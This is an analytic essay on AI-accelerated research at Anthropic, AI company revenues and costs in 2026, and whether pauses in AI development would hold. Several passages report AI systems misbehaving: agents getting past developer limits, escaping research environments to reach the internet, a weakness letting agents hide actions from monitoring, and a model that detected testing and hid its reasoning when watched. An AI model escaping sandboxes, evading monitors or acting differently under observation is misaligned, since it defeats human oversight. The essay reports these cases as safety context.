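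Whether the factor was slightly below or above 2 makes little scientific difference when the uncertainty is this large, but it matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed an early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic has since crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

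METR's independence had other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions.

The result still counts as evidence, even though readers can't reproduce it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. The published scores alone make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but the claim that it has reached a factor of 2 depends much more on trusting METR.

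The figure also doesn't apply to the whole industry. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. This personal estimate predates METR's investigation, but it fits with the smaller acceleration METR found when it included other companies' models.

### How much did AI contribute?

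METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace, and AI would have multiplied that by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used the same factor in their November forecasts. If the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share implies an AI factor of 1.2, and if it is 3 times the old one, a factor of 2.1.

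The 80% is also very uncertain. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. If AI now accounts for just over half of the increase, say 55%, it has multiplied the pace by only about 1.4. Nobody has measured how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's contribution more directly. Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. The increase is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also tests how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal model, Model 2. The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 shows that scores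 on this test don't rise steadily with each new model.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and gains for individuals don't translate directly into gains for a company.

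A 12-fold speedup across anyone's whole job is also hard to believe. Even if AI did its part instantly, it would have to take over eleven-twelfths of the work. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mainly assists them.

METR (2026) had made a similar objection in May, when it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risks of automated research. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

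Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a clearer question: would Anthropic rather keep its AI, or have every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI and without getting tired? If the AI truly made employees four times as productive, the company would be indifferent. The extra hours would help with meetings, planning and reading as well as code, so this is a much more demanding standard than finishing some programs four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models met it.

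### Faster coding and faster research

If coding is half of a researcher's job, coding eight times as fast speeds up the whole job only about 1.8 times. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but this measures the amount of code, not coding speed. If each project needs a fixed amount of code, a researcher who codes eight times as fast would produce only about 1.8 times as much code. As a comment on Kwa's analysis points out, no increase in coding speed could more than double that researcher's output. An eightfold increase means that Anthropic's staff must have changed what they do, for example by writing much more code for each project.

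Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that we can still learn a lot from the increase. If a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, all the standard economic models he considered imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output (Kwa 2026). In one simple model, code and other work contribute equally, and research grows with the square root of each. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

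The assumption about the value of each line is the weak point. When code takes less effort to produce, people write tests, one-off charts and quick experiments they would once have skipped, so the average line may be worth less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. Even if he is right, researchers who produce twice as much must still share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, so the company's progress need not double.

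Controlled trials avoid some of these problems. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI and others without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought it had made them faster. The tools tested are now obsolete, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own gains.

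In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up using AI from late 2025. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than these estimates, because the study was missing many of the developers and tasks that AI would help most.

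| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Obsolete tools |
| METR's follow-up, late 2025 | Tasks took 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | Missed many of the people and tasks with most to gain |
| METR's survey of 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of work | Self-reports |
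| Code merged at Anthropic, mid-2026 | 8 times as much per day | Code is only part of research |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | About 12 times as productive | Informal self-reports |
| METR's judgement of Anthropic as a whole, October 2026 | AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7 | Redacted evidence, one company |

The studies' results differ so much partly because the studies measure different things. A trial of single tasks can miss the benefit of running ten agents at once. A count of merged code leaves out the time people spend deciding what to build. The best evidence would come from an experiment that had the same AI researchers work on realistic projects with and without AI. According to The Decoder, METR says this would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

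### Two reasons for doubt

Naam doubts that benchmark trends reflect what AI can do at work. He reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as roughly flat in 2026, while benchmark scores were rising quickly. If he is right, models could be getting much better at tests without getting much better at the work needed to build their successors.

Naam's evidence is more relevant than a benchmark because it comes from real research. But results on a set of difficult tasks can stay flat even if models now get further before they fail. The length of the tasks that people give to AI also depends on habit and trust, so it may lag behind what the models can do. OpenAI's experience may also differ from Anthropic's. METR's finding is limited to well-specified tasks, so Anthropic could be improving twice as fast on those while both companies progress more slowly on the rest.

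Cunningham and colleagues calculated that research productivity rises by about 9% per ECI point, less than the 15% at which acceleration would sustain itself.

Feedback of that strength could still have a large effect. Since 9 is 60% of 15, each point of progress would, in a simple model, lead to another 0.6 points through better research tools, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 points, including the first. If the number of researchers and the supply of chips kept growing as before, progress could eventually settle at 2.5 times its speed without AI's help. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback well below the self-sustaining level.

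In that case, progress would slow down again if companies could no longer add researchers and chips at the same rate. If the gain per point has instead risen above 15%, as recent increases suggest it eventually could, progress would keep getting faster even without more researchers and chips. Companies are still adding both, so the two possibilities look much the same from outside. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure the gain per point on models like those METR saw at Anthropic, using something better than employees' estimates of their own productivity.

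## Does capability turn into use and revenue?

Brinkman and Grudin's doubts were mainly about revenue, so even a doubling in the speed of progress at Anthropic wouldn't refute them. Their paper compared Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI with revenue from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Copilot had sold 20 million subscriptions at $5, which they counted as $100 million a year. Even if all of it were profit, they wrote, Microsoft would need over a century to recover its investment.

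At $100 million a year, Microsoft would need 130 years to recover its money. But 20 million subscriptions bring in that much only if each one costs $5 a year, and Brinkman and Grudin don't say what period the price covers. At $5 a month, the subscriptions would bring in $1.2 billion a year, and Microsoft would recover its money in about 11 years.

A bigger problem is that they compared an investment in a whole company with the sales of one product, and assumed that those sales would never grow. Microsoft could also get its money back by selling shares. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it wanted from investors to $1.25 trillion by December 2026. At that valuation, a stake of just over 1% would be worth $13 billion. But investors will pay that much only if they expect OpenAI to make large profits eventually, so a high valuation doesn't prove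 that it will.

### Revenue since 2023

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*). Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*). The company then took in $17 billion in a single quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

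Anthropic's figures are much more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private and chooses what to disclose.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which US rules require auditors to check |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Official filing, but quarterly accounts don't need an audit |
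| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2024 and 2025 | $6 billion, then over $20 billion | Statement by its finance chief |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Statement by its finance chief |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
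| OpenAI's weekly users, August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Company statement |

Annualized revenue is the loosest of these measures. A company usually calculates it by scaling up sales from a short period, such as a month, to a full year. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

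In September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion, about $20 billion too high. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* attributes the error to investors who started from $40 billion in August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about, which gives $68 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* instead cites an unnamed person who said the higher number counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia. OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, is compatible with an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of that quarter, but not with one near $70 billion unless nearly all the growth came in the last few weeks.

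### Who uses AI, and who pays

OpenAI says its products reach more than a billion people a week and more than two million businesses, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. The earlier chatbot Zo reached about a million people in its first year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it.

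Brinkman and Grudin pointed out that several early search engines were engaging, but only Google thrived, after it found a way to make money from advertising. OpenAI has built most of its revenue without advertising. It started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, and they already bring in an annualized $3 billion, but that is only 6% of its total revenue.

Brinkman and Grudin also suggested that OpenAI could sell its technology to other businesses and not worry about ChatGPT's revenue. Anthropic's growth shows how well selling to businesses can work. By the end of September 2026, it had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* adds that around 250 had spent at least $10 million. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had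 each spent at least $100,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

These customers tend to increase their spending. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. That is stronger evidence of usefulness than a count of new customers, because these companies had had time to learn whether Claude helped them. But it doesn't prove that they profit from using Claude. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and managers could make the same mistake. Some customers may also still be extending a small trial to the rest of their staff, which would raise spending before anyone knew the results.

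Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A decision by one of these companies could reduce Anthropic's sales even if Claude kept improving.

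### Assistants with language models

Amazon and Apple set out to rebuild Alexa and Siri around LLMs. This is close to a natural experiment, because the speakers, phones and owners stay largely the same while the assistants' knowledge increases enormously. If Boris Katz was right that the old assistants failed because they understood so little, we should expect people to use the new versions for much more than timers and music.

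Revenue is a poor way to judge Alexa's results. When Amazon announced the new version, Alexa+, in February 2025, it set a price of $19.99 a month but included the service in Prime memberships, so Prime members can use it heavily without paying extra. Heavy use could still help Amazon if it kept people subscribed or led them to buy more, but LLM answers cost more to produce than the old assistant's simple responses.

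In March 2025 Apple postponed a more capable version of Siri. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later said the first version hadn't worked reliably enough. Apple had access to language models with far more knowledge than the old Siri, so the delay supports the view that poor reliability can hold a product back even after knowledge has improved.

Amazon had hoped that people would shop through Alexa, and OpenAI tried something similar with Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy from Walmart inside ChatGPT. Observer described the results as underwhelming. Walmart did better with Sparky, a chatbot in its own app. Walmart told investors that about half of the app's users had tried Sparky and that their average orders were 35% larger than other customers'. Sparky didn't necessarily cause the difference, since people with long shopping lists have more reason to ask for help. But the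 contrast suggests that people are more willing to use an agent in a shop they already know, which has little to do with the agent's capability.

Observer also reports possible effects on jobs. Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. The payments company Block cut 40% of its workforce, and its finance chief called AI-driven reductions inevitable. Neither is good evidence of how much work AI can do. Graduate unemployment depends on hiring in general, and executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Observer guesses that only 10–15% of the eventual impact of today's AI has happened so far. It gives no calculation, though businesses could plausibly keep finding uses for existing models for years.

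### Does revenue cover the costs?

Unlike Zo's team, Anthropic now almost covers its costs. Its operating loss (the costs of running the business minus revenue) was about $13 for every dollar of revenue in 2023, $1.76 in 2025, and 4 cents in the first half of 2026.

The press reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid no cash.

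Compute is the biggest operating cost. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that each dollar Anthropic spent on compute brought in less than 70 cents of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 but $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's nine-month figures imply that revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter. The company had bought extra capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. These purchases suggest that customers wanted more than Anthropic had planned to supply.

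OpenAI is much further than Anthropic from covering its costs. In the third quarter, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. Anthropic's adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable charges, gives a profit of 15 cents per dollar. The two companies may adjust their accounts differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. OpenAI serves more than a billion people who don't subscribe, which probably explains some of it. A company can therefore sell LLMs without making large losses.

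Abuse is still a business problem, but Anthropic now loses paying customers when it enforces its usage rules, whereas Zo's trolls only cost Microsoft money. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking those rules. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The share is small enough for the company to survive without it, so abuse is unlikely to end Claude commercially as it ended the airline's check-in assistant.

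### The slowdown in autumn 2026

At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target, according to unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times. They largely blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Users had liked GPT-6, and sales jumped after its launch in September.

If that explanation is right, customers respond quickly to differences in quality. That would be hard to reconcile with a plateau in usefulness, and OpenAI would have to keep improving just to keep its customers. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and that Google's new Neon model was gaining market share. Some spending may therefore have moved to rivals, so the industry as a whole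 could have kept growing. Anthropic hadn't yet reported results for those months.

Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also fell, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

Lower prices explain a little of this. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, growth would have been about 52%. OpenAI has also cut prices, and in October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. When prices fall, usage can grow while revenue stays flat. That would disappoint investors but benefit customers, so flat revenue alone wouldn't mean that AI has stopped becoming more useful.

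Whether this counts as "not living up to expectations" depends on whose expectations. By November, OpenAI had more than doubled its annualized revenue in under a year but still missed its own target by $12 billion. Anthropic's results would presumably have surprised Brinkman and Grudin, and OpenAI's would have surprised them less.

### Revenue and the compute bill

Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. OpenAI has agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If it paid for that in equal parts from 2027 to 2030, it would spend about $188 billion a year, or 3.75 times its annualized revenue in November.

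OpenAI's revenue, starting from $50 billion a year, would have to grow by about 60% annually to total $750 billion over those four years, and that would leave nothing for salaries or other costs. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in 2025 but didn't grow in October and November 2026.

Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Paying them would take 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, though its contracts spread the payments over several years. Tully counts seven agreements worth $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it even if it doesn't use the capacity.

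The company risks paying high short-term prices or turning customers away if it reserves too little compute, and paying for unused chips if it reserves more than customers turn out to need. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has argued that revenue and compute grow together. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* gives her figures, which work out at roughly $10 billion of annualized revenue for each gigawatt of capacity in both 2024 and 2025. But this doesn't show that building another gigawatt causes another $10 billion in sales. OpenAI may have bought more compute because it had more customers, and its revenue didn't grow in October and November 2026, however much capacity it was adding.

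### How a funding shortfall could slow progress

OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and had over $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last almost three years. But its computing bills are due to rise steeply, so it will need more revenue, more investment or new terms from its suppliers well before then. Investors had already become more cautious by December. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after cutting both the amount and its target valuation, according to Forlini.

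If the money ran short, a company would probably cut research before it cut the computing that serves paying customers. Researchers would run fewer experiments, and new models would train on less compute than planned. The next model would then improve less, which would hurt revenue again if customers responded as they apparently did to GPT-6.2. In this way, a plateau in usefulness would lead to a plateau in capability, even if the methods still worked.

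Weak sales would take time to slow AI development, and at first they could speed it up. When customers use less than a company expected, the company must still pay for the chips it reserved, and it can use the idle ones for research. Non-cancellable contracts could therefore keep training compute high for a while after sales stall, and better algorithms would continue to help. Development would slow when the company could no longer pay for its existing contracts or stopped signing new ones.

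One company's shortfall could also affect its rivals. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle depend on OpenAI as a major customer, and if they expect less demand they will build less capacity for everyone. On 4 December, after the report of OpenAI's missed target, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. OpenAI wasn't the only cause, because Nvidia's chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing. A lasting fall would make it more expensive for these companies to raise money for data centres, though share prices can recover within days.

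### AGI before wide adoption

People who expect acceleration can reply that none of this needs to matter much, because a company can build AGI before most businesses have learned to use its current models. The feedback they describe requires only that AI help the company's own researchers. Observer notes in its review of *AI 2027* that agents are selling poorly to consumers while making large gains in coding and research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, although writing code is only part of developing a new model.

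An AI company is also unusually well placed to use its own product. Its staff know how the models fail, it can change its internal software to suit them, and it doesn't have to persuade a legal department to give an agent access to files. Slow adoption at a bank or a hospital may therefore be weak evidence about how quickly AI can improve AI.

The reply is strongest if automation of AI research comes soon. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, when OpenAI could still be funding itself largely with money it has already raised. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share sale, would be even less likely to run short. If automation takes until the mid-2030s, the companies will first need many more customers to pay for most of a decade of rising compute.

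## Would a pause hold, and how long would it delay AGI?

A shortage of money could slow AI development against the companies' wishes. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately paused parts of their work, mostly after AI agents had got past limits their developers had set. These pauses were short and partial, but they are better evidence than the open letters of how a longer pause might go.

### The pauses of 2026

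| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Sales of existing models | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; the large run began again on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments, and outside cybersecurity tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks |
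| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work with weaker models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of other models | GPT-6.2 was on sale by the end of November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller experiments and product releases | At least six weeks |

None of these pauses stopped all of a company's AI research. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

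OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models on 1 October.

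OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know three weeks earlier. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

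Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

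Outsiders cannot confirm the length of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a share-sale document carries legal risk. Anthropic still released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

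### Why companies pause briefly

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. They did not commit to a particular speed, and METR later found that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Companies have also made sure that they can keep going if their rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025, when it said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

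A pause can also end before it achieves its purpose. OpenAI used its August pause partly for more safety tests on Astra. Around half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. 80,000 Hours reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

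The commercial harm from these pauses is difficult to measure. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and complains that it can't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as a disaster. Its shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day. The delay had been in Anthropic's filings for a month, so some investors would already have accounted for it.

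Competition law may also treat an agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. A law requiring every company to slow down would remove both this risk and the fear of losing customers to a rival.

### What governments have done

The US has not passed such a law. President Trump opposes slowing AI, and his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat notes. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development.

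In August the White House was also planning to vet the most capable models before their wide release, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). Vetting could keep a dangerous model from the public, but it would do little to slow research inside the companies.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Amodei welcomed both steps. These steps could make an agreement easier to negotiate, especially if an incident frightens both governments, but neither step limits what a company may train.

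Most new proposals since October have come from companies and researchers. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, partly to address whether federal rules should override state laws. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei called for legislation, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit.

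OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what would make an agreement hold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's own figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't check them.

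### If only American companies slowed down

Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones by training on the outputs of their models (distillation) and copying methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind without an American lead to follow. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones could probably catch up with existing models fairly quickly, but they would then have to make further advances on their own.

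In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument in *How to pace the US frontier*. They added that a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less advanced models and algorithms to steal. This weakens the objection that an American slowdown would hand China the lead, though ChinaTalk's estimate of how far China would fall behind on its own is hypothetical.

According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States also has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so giving up some compute causes a relatively short delay. At the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company that used half as much compute would fall behind by less than four months, provided its algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

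According to Parrack, this could go wrong if China pooled its chips while American companies continued to compete. If four American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only a little over twice as much compute as a single Chinese project. Export controls could also fail, or the United States could misjudge its lead. An American slowdown of a few months therefore looks feasible, but one of several years would probably require China to slow down too.

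### Plan A and Plan S

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how a longer slowdown might work. It is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but the group presents it as a recommendation instead of a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and describes it as the least bad plan it knows of.

In Plan A, the two governments reach an agreement before the United States adopts serious domestic regulation. A few weeks after the plan came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested that domestic rules might have to come first. By December, Lifland wanted American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). If negotiations then failed and China was determined to race, he would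 restart development, but as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Lifland also accepts Plan S, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of AI training runs and ban research aimed at superintelligence. Countries would track AI chips and check how they were used. People could keep using existing AI systems.

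Both plans depend on political support that didn't exist in 2026. They also need each government to believe that the other is complying.

### How to check compliance

Anthropic argued in June that AI training is much easier to hide than missile silos and uses equipment with many other purposes. It also noted that arms-control inspections took decades to develop, as The Decoder reported. Inspectors would probably have to combine several methods.

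Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones, so sales records would give a rough upper limit on how much computation each company or country could do. But they would miss smuggled chips and any that their owners had hidden before the count. They also couldn't tell from a count whether a company was using its chips for a banned training run or to answer customers' questions.

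Visits to data centres could help with that. A very large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity, and inspectors could examine its network and usage logs. Reinforcement learning makes their job harder, because a model writing out attempts at a task can look very similar to one answering customers. A small group of researchers could also develop better algorithms on a cluster too small for anyone to inspect.

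In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. A rule could require it to use no more than, say, 15% on capabilities, leaving the rest for customers and safety research. The auditors would have to decide how to classify work that fits more than one category. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful for AI research.

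Evaluators who work inside a company could help with these judgements. With access similar to an employee's, they could read research plans, talk to staff and see when a training run started. They would still miss a secret project at another site, and a company can stop them from telling the public what they know, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's report.

These methods detect large training runs better than they detect new ideas. This is a serious limitation because better algorithms account for a large part of AI progress, and researchers could save their ideas until a pause ended.

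### How long a one-year pause would delay AGI

The delay depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose training hardware grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make the same hardware three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year.

Now suppose that for 12 months companies stop researching algorithms and training more capable models, but keep installing chips. Without the pause, effective compute would have grown 15-fold. With it, companies have the old algorithms and five times the hardware, so as soon as the pause ends they can train with five times as much effective compute as before, a third of what they would have had without the pause.

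Since growth multiplies, we use logarithms to convert these factors into time:

share of the lost progress regained = ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 59%

delay = 12 months × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 4.9 months

The stored hardware therefore makes up for about seven months of the pause, and the pause delays AGI by about five months. With the somewhat slower hardware growth that Genewein and colleagues report, the delay would be about five and a half months.

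| What happens during a 12-month pause | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve at half the usual rate and hardware keeps growing | 2.4 months |
| Algorithms stop improving and hardware keeps growing | 4.9 months |
| Hardware stops growing and algorithms keep improving | 7.1 months |
| Both stop | 12 months |

The calculation assumes that AGI arrives at a fixed level of effective compute. The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption about an Automated Coder in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But AGI might need a new idea that more chips can't replace. In that case, stopping algorithmic research for a year could delay AGI by the full year.

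It also assumes that companies keep buying chips for a year without better models to sell. Their existing contracts cover many of these chips, but investors might refuse to fund more. It further assumes that companies could use all the new hardware immediately and that their researchers made no progress during the pause. Training also takes time, so the first new models would appear some time after the pause ended.

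Finally, the calculation assumes that growth rates are the same before and after the pause. If METR is right about the doubling at Anthropic, algorithms may now account for more of the total. Hardware growth didn't speed up, so algorithms would have to improve about 45-fold a year to double the overall rate. The same pause would then delay AGI by more than eight months. But a company with five times as many chips could run more AI researchers after the pause and catch up faster than the calculation implies.

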